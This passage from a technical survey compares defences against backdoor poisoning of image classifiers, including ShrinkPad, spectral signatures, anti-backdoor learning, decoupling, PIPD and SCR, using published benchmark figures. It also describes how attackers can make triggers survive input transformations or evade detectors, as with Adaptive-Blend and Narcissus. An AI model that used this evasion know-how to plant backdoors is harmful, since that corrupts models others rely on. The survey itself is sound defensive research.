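The name "Blended" in the table above is misleading for anyone who knows the original attack. Li and colleagues blended the same small square into the image at 20% strength, whereas Chen and colleagues' version can spread a second picture over the entire image. The 1.8% attack success rate therefore shows that ShrinkPad works against a faint patch, but doesn't show whether it works against an image-wide overlay.

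The movement formula explains why overlays can be harder to disrupt. For every margin d, the point x = 32d/k doesn't move, and it always lies within the image. With k = 4, the area around it that moves by less than a pixel covers between a sixteenth and a quarter of the picture. Part of an image-wide trigger always falls in this area, while a small patch is unlikely to. A broad, smooth pattern also loses little to blurring and still looks much the same after moving two pixels.

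A warp trigger may also survive shrinking if the network has learned to respond to curved edges rather than to particular pixels. Shrinking an image by an eighth reduces a one-pixel bend to seven eighths of a pixel, so straight edges remain slightly curved.

Two later papers found that some of these triggers survive ShrinkPad. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested it against LF, an attack that adds a smooth low-frequency pattern to the whole image. On CIFAR-10, LF's success rate was 99.7% without a defence and 96.8% with ShrinkPad. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced WaNet's success rate only from 98.5% to 86.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.9% to 92.3%.

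Hu and colleagues' results for small patches deserve less weight. Their attack success rates for BadNets and Blended under ShrinkPad, 1.6% and 1.8%, are identical to those Li and colleagues reported for VGG-19, so they may not be separate measurements. The earlier work has no corresponding figure for WaNet.

ShrinkPad does weaken some image-wide triggers. Li and colleagues also tried a faint noise-like pattern over the whole image, computed to mislead a clean classifier. ShrinkPad cut its success rate from 100% to 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34. Such a pattern depends on fine detail, which interpolation averages away, and its neighbouring pixels can differ so much that a small shift spoils the match. A trigger's smoothness may therefore matter as much as how much of the image it covers.

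### Training on shrunken images

Shrinking the training images too should reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because the network would learn from small objects with black borders and recognise them better at test time. But this would also shrink the poisoned images, so the network could learn the shrunken trigger.

Shrinking and padding the training images as well as the test images would defeat the purpose of the defence if the padding were fixed. A corner patch would land in the same place, with the same blur, in every image, so it would be about as easy to learn as the original. Random padding makes the patch harder to learn because it can appear in 25 positions. But a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can still learn to recognise the patch in different positions.

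The best evidence comes from an attack that Li and colleagues designed to survive ShrinkPad. The poisoned images are randomly mirrored, shrunk and padded before training, so the backdoor becomes robust to those changes. With a four-pixel shrink at test time, BadNets then succeeded on 100% of triggered images on both networks, and the faint patch succeeded on at least 98.7%. The label-consistent attack reached 90.9% on VGG-19 and 98.7% on ResNet-34.

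In these runs, Li and colleagues also transformed the clean training images, to rule out the possibility that the network had learned the black border itself as a trigger. The setup therefore closely resembles a defence that shrinks the whole training set. Attack success stayed near 100%. They did not report clean accuracy for these runs, so the expected gain in accuracy remains untested.

Random transformations make a backdoor harder to learn when the attacker has few images. The label-consistent attack used about 1,250 poisoned images, compared with roughly 12,500 or more for BadNets. On VGG-19, transforming the poisoned images during training lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate from 95.6% to 86.0% when no defence was applied. If 1,250 images are spread over 25 positions, the network sees about 50 examples of each position. A defender who trains on randomly shrunken images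 might therefore weaken a small attack, although this one still usually succeeded.

The defence worked again, and attack success dropped sharply, when Li and colleagues shrank the test images further than the training had covered. A defender could therefore shrink images more at test time than during training, but that would bring back the mismatch between training and test images and probably lower clean accuracy. An attacker who expected the larger shrink could also prepare for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 workshop paper that such an attack is easy to design once the attacker knows which transformations the defender uses.

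Ordinary augmentation may give a backdoor some of this tolerance without any effort by the attacker. Li and colleagues stamped the trigger after random cropping, so the patch was in the same place in every training image. In a real poisoning attack, the attacker supplies images that already contain the trigger. The victim's random crops then move it by up to four pixels, so the trained network may already respond to a shifted patch.

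The original experiments may therefore have been unusually favourable to ShrinkPad. BackdoorBox later let users choose where in the augmentation sequence to add the trigger, and its developers said that most existing code added it only at the end. This choice could change ShrinkPad's results considerably, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between adding the trigger at the end and adding it earlier.

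### Later tests of ShrinkPad

Three papers from 2026 used ShrinkPad as a baseline for new defences. Miah and Bi trained a ResNet-18 with a 6-by-6 BadNets patch. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, in *Beyond Small Patches*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels, used a ResNet-50 and poisoned 10% of the training images. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, in *Kill it with FIRE*, also poisoned 10% but used a variant of ResNet-18 and measured only recovered accuracy for ShrinkPad. The table compares their BadNets results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the original ShrinkPad results.

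| Study and network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ShrinkPad | Attack success, ShrinkPad | Recovered accuracy, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, VGG-19 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 1.6 | – |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Miah and Bi, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 69.9 | 49.5 | 38.6 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 | – |
| Ahlers and colleagues, ResNet-18 variant | 91.9 | – | – | 67.4 |

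Miah and Bi's results are the worst for ShrinkPad on both clean accuracy and backdoor removal. The larger patch could explain part of the high attack success rate. If a 3-by-3 patch moves three pixels horizontally and vertically, it no longer overlaps its old position, whereas a 6-by-6 patch still covers a quarter of it. If the patches move two pixels each way, the overlaps are 11% and 44%. A network that has learned to respond to part of the larger patch could still recognise it.

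The patch size doesn't explain why clean accuracy fell by 25 points. Miah and Bi attribute the drop to padding, but Li and colleagues also used padding and lost at most 4.3 points. A larger shrink would lower clean accuracy, but it should also have weakened the attack. Miah and Bi do not state the shrink size they used. Different augmentation during training could have contributed to both problems.

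Their results on other datasets suggest another problem with the settings. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, average clean accuracy was 93.3% without a defence and 8.2% with ShrinkPad. Ahlers and colleagues also applied ShrinkPad to GTSRB and recovered the right label for 91.7% of triggered images in one of the attacks they tested, so shrinking need not make traffic signs unrecognisable. The difference in networks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

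The Fashion-MNIST result is equally surprising. Miah and Bi measured an average clean accuracy of 28.1% with ShrinkPad, although the images already have a black background, so a black border should do little harm. The order of the processing steps may be the cause. If a program pads an image after rescaling its pixel values to an average of zero, the border is grey instead of black. This is only a guess, but a small difference in code like this could make an otherwise mild defence damaging.

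In Miah and Bi's BadNets test, about half of the triggered images did not receive the target label. The model labelled roughly three quarters of those correctly, which is close to its accuracy on clean images with ShrinkPad applied. Against the label-consistent attack, ShrinkPad cut attack success to 2.5%, but recovered accuracy was only 36.4%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's clean accuracy figures are hard to interpret for another reason. With ShrinkPad, they ranged from 41.7% for the model poisoned with Blended to 86.1% for a model poisoned with a simulated physical sticker. Without a defence, the same models scored between 91.0% and 93.7%. ShrinkPad treats clean images the same way whatever the attack, so either the models reacted very differently to shrinking or the settings varied. The attack success rate of 7.1% for Blended also means little, because at a clean accuracy of 41.7%, evenly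 spread errors would put 6.5% of clean images from other classes in the target class.

The effect of shrinking also depends on image size. A four-pixel shrink reduces a 32-pixel image by 12.5%, but a 224-pixel image by less than 2%. A defender would have to shrink the 224-pixel image by 28 pixels to have the same effect. With ShrinkPad on ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the attack success rate was 8.4% for BadNets, 76.2% for the simulated sticker and 77.8% for the label-consistent attack.

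Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried more complicated triggers on CIFAR-10. When an image contained two separate triggers, the attack success rate was still 38.5% after ShrinkPad, probably because either trigger could activate the backdoor. The rate was 47.3% for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image.

Ahlers and colleagues' results varied almost as much between attacks. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad recovered the true label for 67.4% of images with a BadNets trigger and 65.6% with a WaNet trigger, but only 33.8% with a Blended trigger. The WaNet attack was thus much less effective than in Hu and colleagues' test, where it still succeeded on 86.5% of shrunken images. With a deeper network, ShrinkPad recovered the true label for only 49.7% of WaNet images, so the network also has a considerable effect.

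### Newer ways to clean the input

Several newer defences also alter the test image but try to restore what they damage. ZIP blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to fill in the lost detail. SampDetox adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. The generator is meant to restore the object but not the trigger.

Lite-BD, Miah and Bi's own method, shrinks the image and then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which sharpens low-resolution pictures. This restores the object to its original size and leaves no black border. The trigger also returns to its original position, so the method relies on destroying the trigger's detail instead of moving it. If the classifier's label doesn't change, a second stage removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad gradients to fine texture, and checks whether the label changes.

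The table gives Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 results as clean accuracy / attack success / recovered accuracy, in per cent. The last column is the average running time per image over all ten of their attacks.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 69.9 / 49.5 / 38.6 | 73.1 / 29.9 / 35.0 | 55.6 / 59.2 / 39.5 | 73.2 / 2.5 / 36.4 | – |
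| ZIP | 88.6 / 100 / 2.2 | 88.1 / 6.4 / 72.4 | 87.9 / 5.4 / 82.7 | 87.1 / 100 / 2.2 | 1.70 |
| SampDetox | 76.3 / 98.8 / 3.4 | 77.2 / 6.3 / 64.8 | 78.8 / 5.4 / 73.7 | 79.4 / 93.8 / 8.4 | 6.17 |
| Lite-BD | 86.5 / 2.4 / 91.1 | 88.5 / 2.3 / 83.8 | 88.6 / 5.2 / 87.7 | 88.9 / 0.0 / 87.9 | 0.05 |

ZIP and SampDetox did well against the image-wide Blended and WaNet triggers, where ShrinkPad did badly, but failed almost completely against the BadNets patch. Miah and Bi suggest that a 6-by-6 patch is large enough for the diffusion models to reconstruct. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's BadNets experiments support this explanation, since ZIP left 5.6% attack success with a 3-by-3 patch and 39.1% with a 7-by-7 patch.

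As one would expect from a method based on blurring, Lite-BD's first stage performed poorly against the smooth LF pattern and a faint striped pattern called SIG. In a test on 1,000 images per attack, the attack success rates after this stage were 94.4% for LF and 95.3% for SIG. Adding the second stage reduced these rates to 11.1% and 22.6%, but recovered accuracy for SIG was only 48.4%.

The second stage can also cause Lite-BD to misclassify clean images. Lite-BD treats any change of label as a sign that it has removed a trigger, and it keeps the new label. A triggered image usually changes label in the first stage and skips the second. A clean image that keeps its correct label goes on to the second stage, where each frequency band is another chance to mislabel it. This may be why Lite-BD classified triggered BadNets images more accurately than clean ones.

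Lite-BD's lead was smaller on other datasets, and on GTSRB it trailed SampDetox, averaging 82.6% clean accuracy and 68.0% recovered accuracy compared with 87.5% and 78.3%. Miah and Bi point out that the diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox were trained on the same datasets as the classifiers, whereas Lite-BD's super-resolution network was trained on unrelated images.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, alters only part of the image. It divides the image into regions, fills in each of the smaller ones in turn from its surroundings, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It then repaints every region where this changed the prediction. On CIFAR-10, TRIM averaged 85.8% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success over five attacks, compared with 73.3% and 8.8% for ShrinkPad. These tests used 3-by-3 triggers and did not include a warping attack, which has no separate region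 to repaint.

TRIM can also destroy useful parts of a picture. In a sensitivity test on ImageNet-10, raising the setting that controls how much of the image it may repaint from 0.15 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%, while attack success rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. On these larger images, TRIM took about seven seconds per image when it repainted with a diffusion model.

FIRE, the method of Ahlers and colleagues, corrects the network's internal features rather than the image. It estimates the change that a trigger causes in those features by comparing triggered images with clean ones and each triggered image with a blurred and recoloured copy of itself. It subtracts this change at the earliest layer where doing so alters the prediction. The estimate improves as more triggered images arrive. The next table shows recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for their ResNet-18 variant.

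| Attack | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first triggered image | FIRE, tenth triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 86.2 |
| Blended | 33.8 | 45.0 | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| WaNet | 65.6 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 71.4 |

ShrinkPad was the fastest of the three, at about 3 milliseconds per image. FIRE took 12 to 17 milliseconds, and ZIP took about 1.4 seconds. ShrinkPad also did much better than FIRE on the first triggered image, which could matter if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

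FIRE needs far more from the defender than ShrinkPad does. It requires access to the network's internal features, 100 clean images in the main tests, and a separate detector to flag triggered images first. When a fifth of the flagged images were clean, average recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 68.5%. FIRE searches for a layer where the prediction changes, so it risks giving those clean images a wrong label, but Ahlers and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

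FIRE and ShrinkPad can also work together. Ahlers and colleagues tried a version of FIRE that compares each triggered image with its ShrinkPad copy and needs no clean images. This version matched ShrinkPad's recovered accuracy on the first image and then exceeded it for six of the seven attacks.

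## How detection and retraining works, and what its own tests show

Detection and retraining picks out the training images that look poisoned and trains a new model on the rest as usual. In contrast, DP-SGD clips the gradient of every training image and adds noise, and ShrinkPad shrinks and pads every test image. Because most training images are clean, detection and retraining can keep clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

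In tests by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, whether the backdoor survived depended on which images were removed before retraining. They removed the images that their detector had flagged and retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.61% and attack success 0.54%. As a control, they removed the same number of images from each class at random, which gave almost the same clean accuracy, 94.58%, but an attack success of 93.56%. Both clean accuracies were less than 0.4 percentage points below the 94.97% reached by training on the original unpoisoned data.

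### What detection errors leave behind

A detector's quality depends on its detection rate (the share of poisoned images it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean images it flags). The table applies four pairs of these rates to the CIFAR-10 example, which has 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones. All but the third pair are published averages for detectors described below.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Poisoned images left in | Clean images removed |
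|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.06% | 1 | 29 |
| 99.4% | 13.6% | 15 | 6,460 |
| 97% | 1% | 75 | 475 |
| 90.64% | 1.07% | 234 | 508 |

Missing poisoned images is usually the more serious error. Turner and colleagues' patch attack worked with about 75 poisoned images, so if a training set contains 2,500, a detector has to find more than 97% of them to leave fewer than 75. Finding 90% would leave 250, which could be enough to plant the backdoor again during retraining.

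False alarms can do much more harm when they fall on one class than when they are spread over all classes. Huang and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups the images with each label by their internal features and discards suspicious groups. Against BadNets it left 42,500 images, none of them poisoned, but the retrained model's clean accuracy was 85.90%. With another detector, which also left 42,500 images, clean accuracy was 92.99%.

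Activation clustering probably deleted the whole "cat" class. If the attacker took all 2,500 images from other classes, exactly 7,500 images were labelled "cat", the same number that activation clustering removed. A model trained without this label would get every cat wrong, so even with 95% accuracy on the other nine classes it would score about 85.5% overall. It would also never predict "cat", which fits the attack success rate of exactly 0% that Huang and colleagues measured.

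### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned images among the features of a network that has already learned the backdoor. Their procedure is:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, take the network's internal features for every image with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v along which these features vary most.
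4. Score each image by the square of its component along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method works because the poisoned images create variation. Suppose a share r of the images labelled "cat" is poisoned, and the average features of the clean and poisoned groups differ by a vector Δ. Mixing the two groups adds variance r(1 − r)‖Δ‖² along Δ. If this is large compared with the ordinary variation among cat images, v points mostly along Δ, and the poisoned images lie far out in that direction.

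Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if r is below one half and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/r,

where σ² here is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. "Separate" means that some cut-off puts less than a share r of each group on the wrong side. With 2,500 poisoned images among 7,500, the averages must be at least 4.2σ apart. With 75 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones, they must be about 20σ apart, so a small attack is harder to find.

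In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker drew a small mark on 250 or 500 pictures of one class and relabelled them as another, a poisoning rate of about 0.5% or 1%. The removal step caught every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs and missed 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, attack success was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for the clean network, even though the stricter setting had removed 7,500 images.

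When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to raw pixels instead of features, the trigger's signal was too weak to detect. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase the natural variation. It missed at most six poisoned images in any of those runs.

Against larger attacks, the defence failed either because it removed too few images or because it ranked them poorly. In Huang and colleagues' tests with 2,500 BadNets images, the higher setting removed 1,500 images from the target class. Of these, 1,314 were poisoned, so the ranking was good, but 1,186 poisoned images remained and attack success was still 99.99%. Removing more images might have solved this problem, but it would have helped less against WaNet and the label-consistent attack, where the ranking was poor. At the lower setting, the 750 images removed from the target class included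 no poisoned images in the WaNet test and only 33 in the label-consistent test.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method can pick out the wrong group. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that it flagged 51.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but only 38.9% of the BadNets images, which is worse than choosing at random. With 5,000 poisoned images, at least half of the images with the target label are poisoned, so the average lies close to the poisoned group and the real members of the class can look like the outliers. Tran and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring r to be below one half.

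### Anti-backdoor learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) detect poisoned images by how quickly a network learns them. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images fell steadily but much more slowly.

Du and colleagues treat a high loss as the sign of a poisoned image, which seems to contradict this, but the loss depends on whether the network has learned the trigger. A truck labelled "cat" has a high loss at first and a very low one once the network connects the patch with the label. In Du and colleagues' experiment, clipping had kept the network from making that connection.

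Anti-backdoor learning has three steps:

1. For the early epochs, train on everything, but replace each image's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5. If an image's loss falls below 0.5, the update pushes it back up.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the other 99% as usual, while raising the loss on the 1%.

The first step widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. Clean images tend to stay near a loss of 0.5, which means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. Many poisoned images fall well below that loss because the trigger is easy to learn. Filtering by loss during ordinary training works less well, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean images reach a low one by about the 20th epoch.

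In the CIFAR-10 example, the second step isolates 500 images. Even if all of them are poisoned, another 2,000 stay in the training set with their false labels, and the third step must cancel their effect. All the poisoned images share one trigger and one label, so training the model against the label "cat" on 500 of them also weakens the link between trigger and label for the rest. Li, Koren and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half the training set was poisoned.

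This unlearning step can damage the model. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so unlearning can keep raising it long after the backdoor has gone. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) found that clean accuracy fell sharply as unlearning reduced attack success. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, it reports that anti-backdoor learning averaged 89.41% clean accuracy and a 2.70% attack success rate, compared with 94.04% clean accuracy with no defence.

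### The decoupling defence

Huang and colleagues try to stop the network from learning the trigger in the first place. They observed that poisoned images form their own cluster after ordinary training. When they trained the network without labels, the poisoned images instead lay near other images of the objects they showed. Their defence therefore separates learning features from learning labels:

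1. **Self-supervised features.** Remove all the labels and train the feature layers with SimCLR. This method makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different images apart.
2. **A classifier on frozen features.** Freeze those layers and train only the final classification layers, using every image and its label. Rank the images by their loss and trust the labels of the lowest 50%.
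3. **Semi-supervised tuning.** Train the whole network on the trusted half with labels and the other half without. Repeat the ranking after every epoch.

The first stage uses no labels, so nothing connects the square with "cat". SimCLR's random crops, colour changes and blurring also damage the trigger. The features of a patched truck are therefore likely to resemble those of other trucks.

The second stage then turns the false label into a clue. The classifier sees an image that looks like a truck but has the label "cat", so its loss tends to stay high. Huang and colleagues strengthen this effect with symmetric cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the model gives to the image's label, the loss is

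0.1 · (−log p) + c · (1 − p),

where c is a positive constant. The ordinary loss, −log p, pulls harder and harder as p approaches zero, so mislabelled images have a strong influence. The pull of the second term on p is constant, and the small weight on the first term makes the classifier less inclined to fit false labels.

The trusted half contained only eight of the 2,500 poisoned images for BadNets, six for Blended and 38 for WaNet, and 13 of 1,250 for the label-consistent attack. The last result is surprising because that attack leaves the labels correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's perturbations make the images resemble other classes to the network, even though a person still sees the right object.

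As a detector, this filter has a very high false-alarm rate. In the BadNets test, it marked 25,000 images as untrusted, of which 22,508 were clean. That is 47.4% of all clean images. The third stage limits the harm because it removes only the labels and still trains on the images. MixMatch, the semi-supervised method, fills in the missing labels with the model's own predictions. If the model labels a patched truck "truck", that image can even help teach the model to ignore the patch.

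Huang and colleagues tested the method with parts left out, which shows where accuracy falls and where it recovers. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success on CIFAR-10, both in per cent.

| Version | BadNets | WaNet | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| All stages, but features learned with labels | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
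| Frozen self-supervised features, ordinary loss | 82.25 / 5.20 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
| Frozen features, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
| Frozen features, classifier tuned on the trusted half only | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
| Full method | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

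The defence needs self-supervised features. When Huang and colleagues learned the features with labels instead and left the later stages unchanged, the backdoor survived almost intact. A network that already connects the trigger with "cat" gives poisoned images a low loss, so they probably ended up in the trusted half.

Freezing the self-supervised features removed most of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points with BadNets. Tuning the classifier on only the trusted half of the images lowered it by another 3.4 points, because the other images no longer contributed. Full semi-supervised tuning then raised clean accuracy from 78.94% to 92.41%, only 2.5 points below the undefended model. Most of the recovery therefore comes from retraining all the layers and using the untrusted images again.

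The defence isn't very sensitive to the choice of self-supervised method. MoCo-V2 and BYOL, used in place of SimCLR, gave clean accuracies between 90.1% and 93.0%, with attack success below 1.4%. The defence also worked at poisoning rates up to 20%. Huang and colleagues warn that trusting too large a share of the labels can let the backdoor return. They estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as much computation as ordinary supervised training, and MixMatch about twice as much.

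Chen, Wu and Zhou found that the filter caught only 80.67% of BadNets images, which would leave 483 of 2,500 with trusted labels, compared with Huang and colleagues' eight. But the clean accuracy and attack success they list for the same attack, 92.41% and 0.96%, are identical to Huang and colleagues' published results, so Chen, Wu and Zhou may not have measured them in the same run as the filter's accuracy. The repeated ranking in the third stage could also correct some early mistakes. Either way, the defence's final results don't show how accurate its first selection was.

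Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works. This attacker has the whole clean dataset, trains a copy of the self-supervised network, and designs a trigger meant to make poisoned images cluster together in that network's features. The trigger may cover the whole image and need not be inconspicuous. The decoupling defence reduced attack success from 99.70% to 1.02%, with clean accuracy of 93.21%.

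The trigger probably failed because the defender's network started from different random values and learned different features, as Huang and colleagues suggest. This is good evidence that the defence works against a trigger tuned to one copy of the network, but weaker evidence that it works against triggers that transfer across many copies or attacks that target the loss ranking instead of the features.

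### Progressive isolation

Chen, Wu and Zhou's method, PIPD, starts with a small set of very suspicious images and uses it to find the rest. It combines the early-loss signal from anti-backdoor learning with a search through the network's features:

1. Train with the modified loss from anti-backdoor learning. Take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.
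2. In each convolutional layer, compare the two sets channel by channel. A channel is one of the layer's feature detectors.
3. Select the channels that respond much more strongly to the suspicious set. A channel's score is its highest value on that set, minus the mean plus three standard deviations of its values on the clean set.
4. For every training image, add up the values of the selected channels. Split these totals into a high group, which is probably poisoned, and a low group, which is probably clean.
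5. Add the low group to the clean set and repeat from step 2, eight times in all.

Each round gives a better estimate of how clean images behave, which improves the choice of channels. Chen, Wu and Zhou showed this at a poisoning rate of 20%. After one round, the false-alarm rate was around 30%, and a model trained on the result still had a BadNets attack success rate of 99.81%. After two rounds, that success rate was 0.54%. The Blended attack's success rate was 98.73% after one round, 50.46% after two and 0.72% after three.

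The final training stage also changes the unlearning step. The model learns normally from the clean group, and raises the loss on a flagged image only while the model still gives that image the attacker's label. This limit removes the main cause of damage in anti-backdoor learning.

On CIFAR-10, PIPD had an average detection rate of 99.95% and an average false-alarm rate of 0.06% across seven attacks, most of them at a poisoning rate of 5%. It made no errors on six of the seven. On Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, it had a detection rate of 99.65% and a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. Across nine attacks, the trained models had an average clean accuracy of 94.50% and an average attack success rate of 0.43%.

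The detection averages leave out two of the harder attacks, WaNet and an adaptive patch attack designed to hide among clean features. Chen, Wu and Zhou report that attack success on the trained models was 0.91% for WaNet and 1.19% for the adaptive patch, so the detector must have worked reasonably well on both. In a separate test on the adaptive patch, detection stayed above 99.6% even when 80% of the initial suspicious set was clean.

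### Repair from the lowest-loss images

*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) starts with a finished, backdoored model and ranks the training images by symmetric cross-entropy loss. It keeps the lowest-loss images from each class, 2,500 in total, as a substitute for trusted clean data. It uses these to set upper limits on the network's internal values, because triggers tend to produce unusually high ones, and then retrains only the final classification layer.

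Selecting low-loss images as clean can let in poisoned ones, because this model has already learned the trigger and can have a very low loss on them. Anti-backdoor learning, by contrast, treats images with very low loss as suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that selecting more images eventually lowered clean accuracy and raised attack success, which they attribute to poisoned images entering the set.

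The results were still useful, perhaps because the limits on internal values provide much of the protection and only one class contains poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, PAD-FT reduced BadNets attack success from 89.52% to 8.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.35% to 82.46%. With WaNet, attack success fell from 99.98% to 10.50% and clean accuracy from 91.45% to 86.03%. PAD-FT loses more accuracy than full retraining does in its best results, but needs much less computation.

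### When poisoned images do not stand out

All these methods need poisoned images to differ measurably from clean ones. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) gives the usual reason to expect a difference in the model's features. For the model to label a truck as a "cat", the trigger's signal must outweigh everything else in the image. Only poisoned images carry this strong signal, so their features form a separate group.

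An attacker can try to weaken the signal so that poisoned and clean images overlap, as in the Adaptive-Blend attack. In Li, Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an older detector called SCAn found 99.1% of ordinary Blended images but none of the Adaptive-Blend ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the poisoning rate was 10% for Blended and only 1% for Adaptive-Blend, but the backdoor still worked at that lower rate.

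Attacks with correct labels can be just as hard to find. In the comparison in *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures detected 93.1% of BadNets images but only 12.1% of those from Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels unchanged. Anti-backdoor learning's rate fell from 86.4% to 1.8%. These two older methods relied on the wrong sign for detecting Narcissus images. Other detectors did much better on them, including ASSET, which found 92.1%.

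The choice of layer also matters. Experiments in *FLARE* (2024) show that poisoned images may separate from clean ones in the early or middle layers of a network but not in the late ones. One version of WaNet with several target labels showed no clear separation in most layers. A detector that examines only the last layers can therefore miss an attack visible in earlier ones. PIPD reduces this risk by using every convolutional layer.

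Anti-backdoor learning has particular trouble with attacks that the model learns slowly. In Li, Koren and colleagues' own tests, three of the nine attacks did not reach a near-zero loss within two epochs. They argue that this limits the attacker, since a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned images or works less often. This is partly true, but it doesn't guarantee detection. Yang and colleagues tested eight existing detectors, using only attacks with a success rate above 80%. On every dataset, each detector still missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack.

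Attacks that poison very few images cause a different problem for methods that isolate a fixed share of the data. If only 75 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, the 500 images that anti-backdoor learning sets aside must include at least 425 clean ones. The unlearning step then teaches the model to get those clean images wrong. PIPD begins with the same number of suspicious images, so at least 85% of them would be clean, a slightly higher share than in Chen, Wu and Zhou's hardest test.

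### Newer detectors

PSBD, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues, tests how easily a network's predictions change under dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network's internal signal. The predicted label then changes for many clean images, often to the target label, while poisoned images tend to keep theirs because the trigger's signal is so strong.

For each training image, the defender takes the probability of the predicted label without dropout and subtracts its average over three runs with dropout. A small difference is suspicious. The defender also needs some unlabelled clean images to set the amount of dropout and the threshold. A quarter of these clean images score below the threshold, so the method produces many false alarms by design.

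On CIFAR-10, PSBD averaged a 99.4% detection rate and a 13.6% false-alarm rate over seven attacks. It found 98.2% of the Adaptive-Blend images that SCAn had missed. PSBD had a clean validation set of 2,500 images, equal to 5% of the training set, an advantage that the decoupling defence and PIPD lacked. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its average detection rate was 92.9%.

PSBD did worse in a later test by Yang and colleagues. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%, it detected an average of 74.07% of poisoned images, with a false alarm rate of 19.94%. Nearly all of the drop came from three attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. PSBD detected 14.08%, 2.60% and 0.20% of the poisoned images in these attacks, and averaged about 97% on the other nine. Yang and colleagues also gave it only 30 clean images per class, far fewer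 than in the original tests, which may have made its settings less reliable.

For every training image, SCR, their own method, finds the weighted average of clean images from the same class that best matches the image's features, and subtracts it. This removes much of the ordinary variation within a class. SCR then checks whether many of the remainders in one class point in the same direction, as they should if the images share a trigger. It searches for poisoned images only in classes where this shared shift is unusually strong.

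With 30 clean images per class, SCR detected at least 98.2% of poisoned images in each of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, including the three that defeated PSBD. On average, it detected 99.71% of poisoned images, with a false-alarm rate of 1.96%. When Yang and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned training sets, it flagged no images. Without the check for unusual classes, the average false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.07%.

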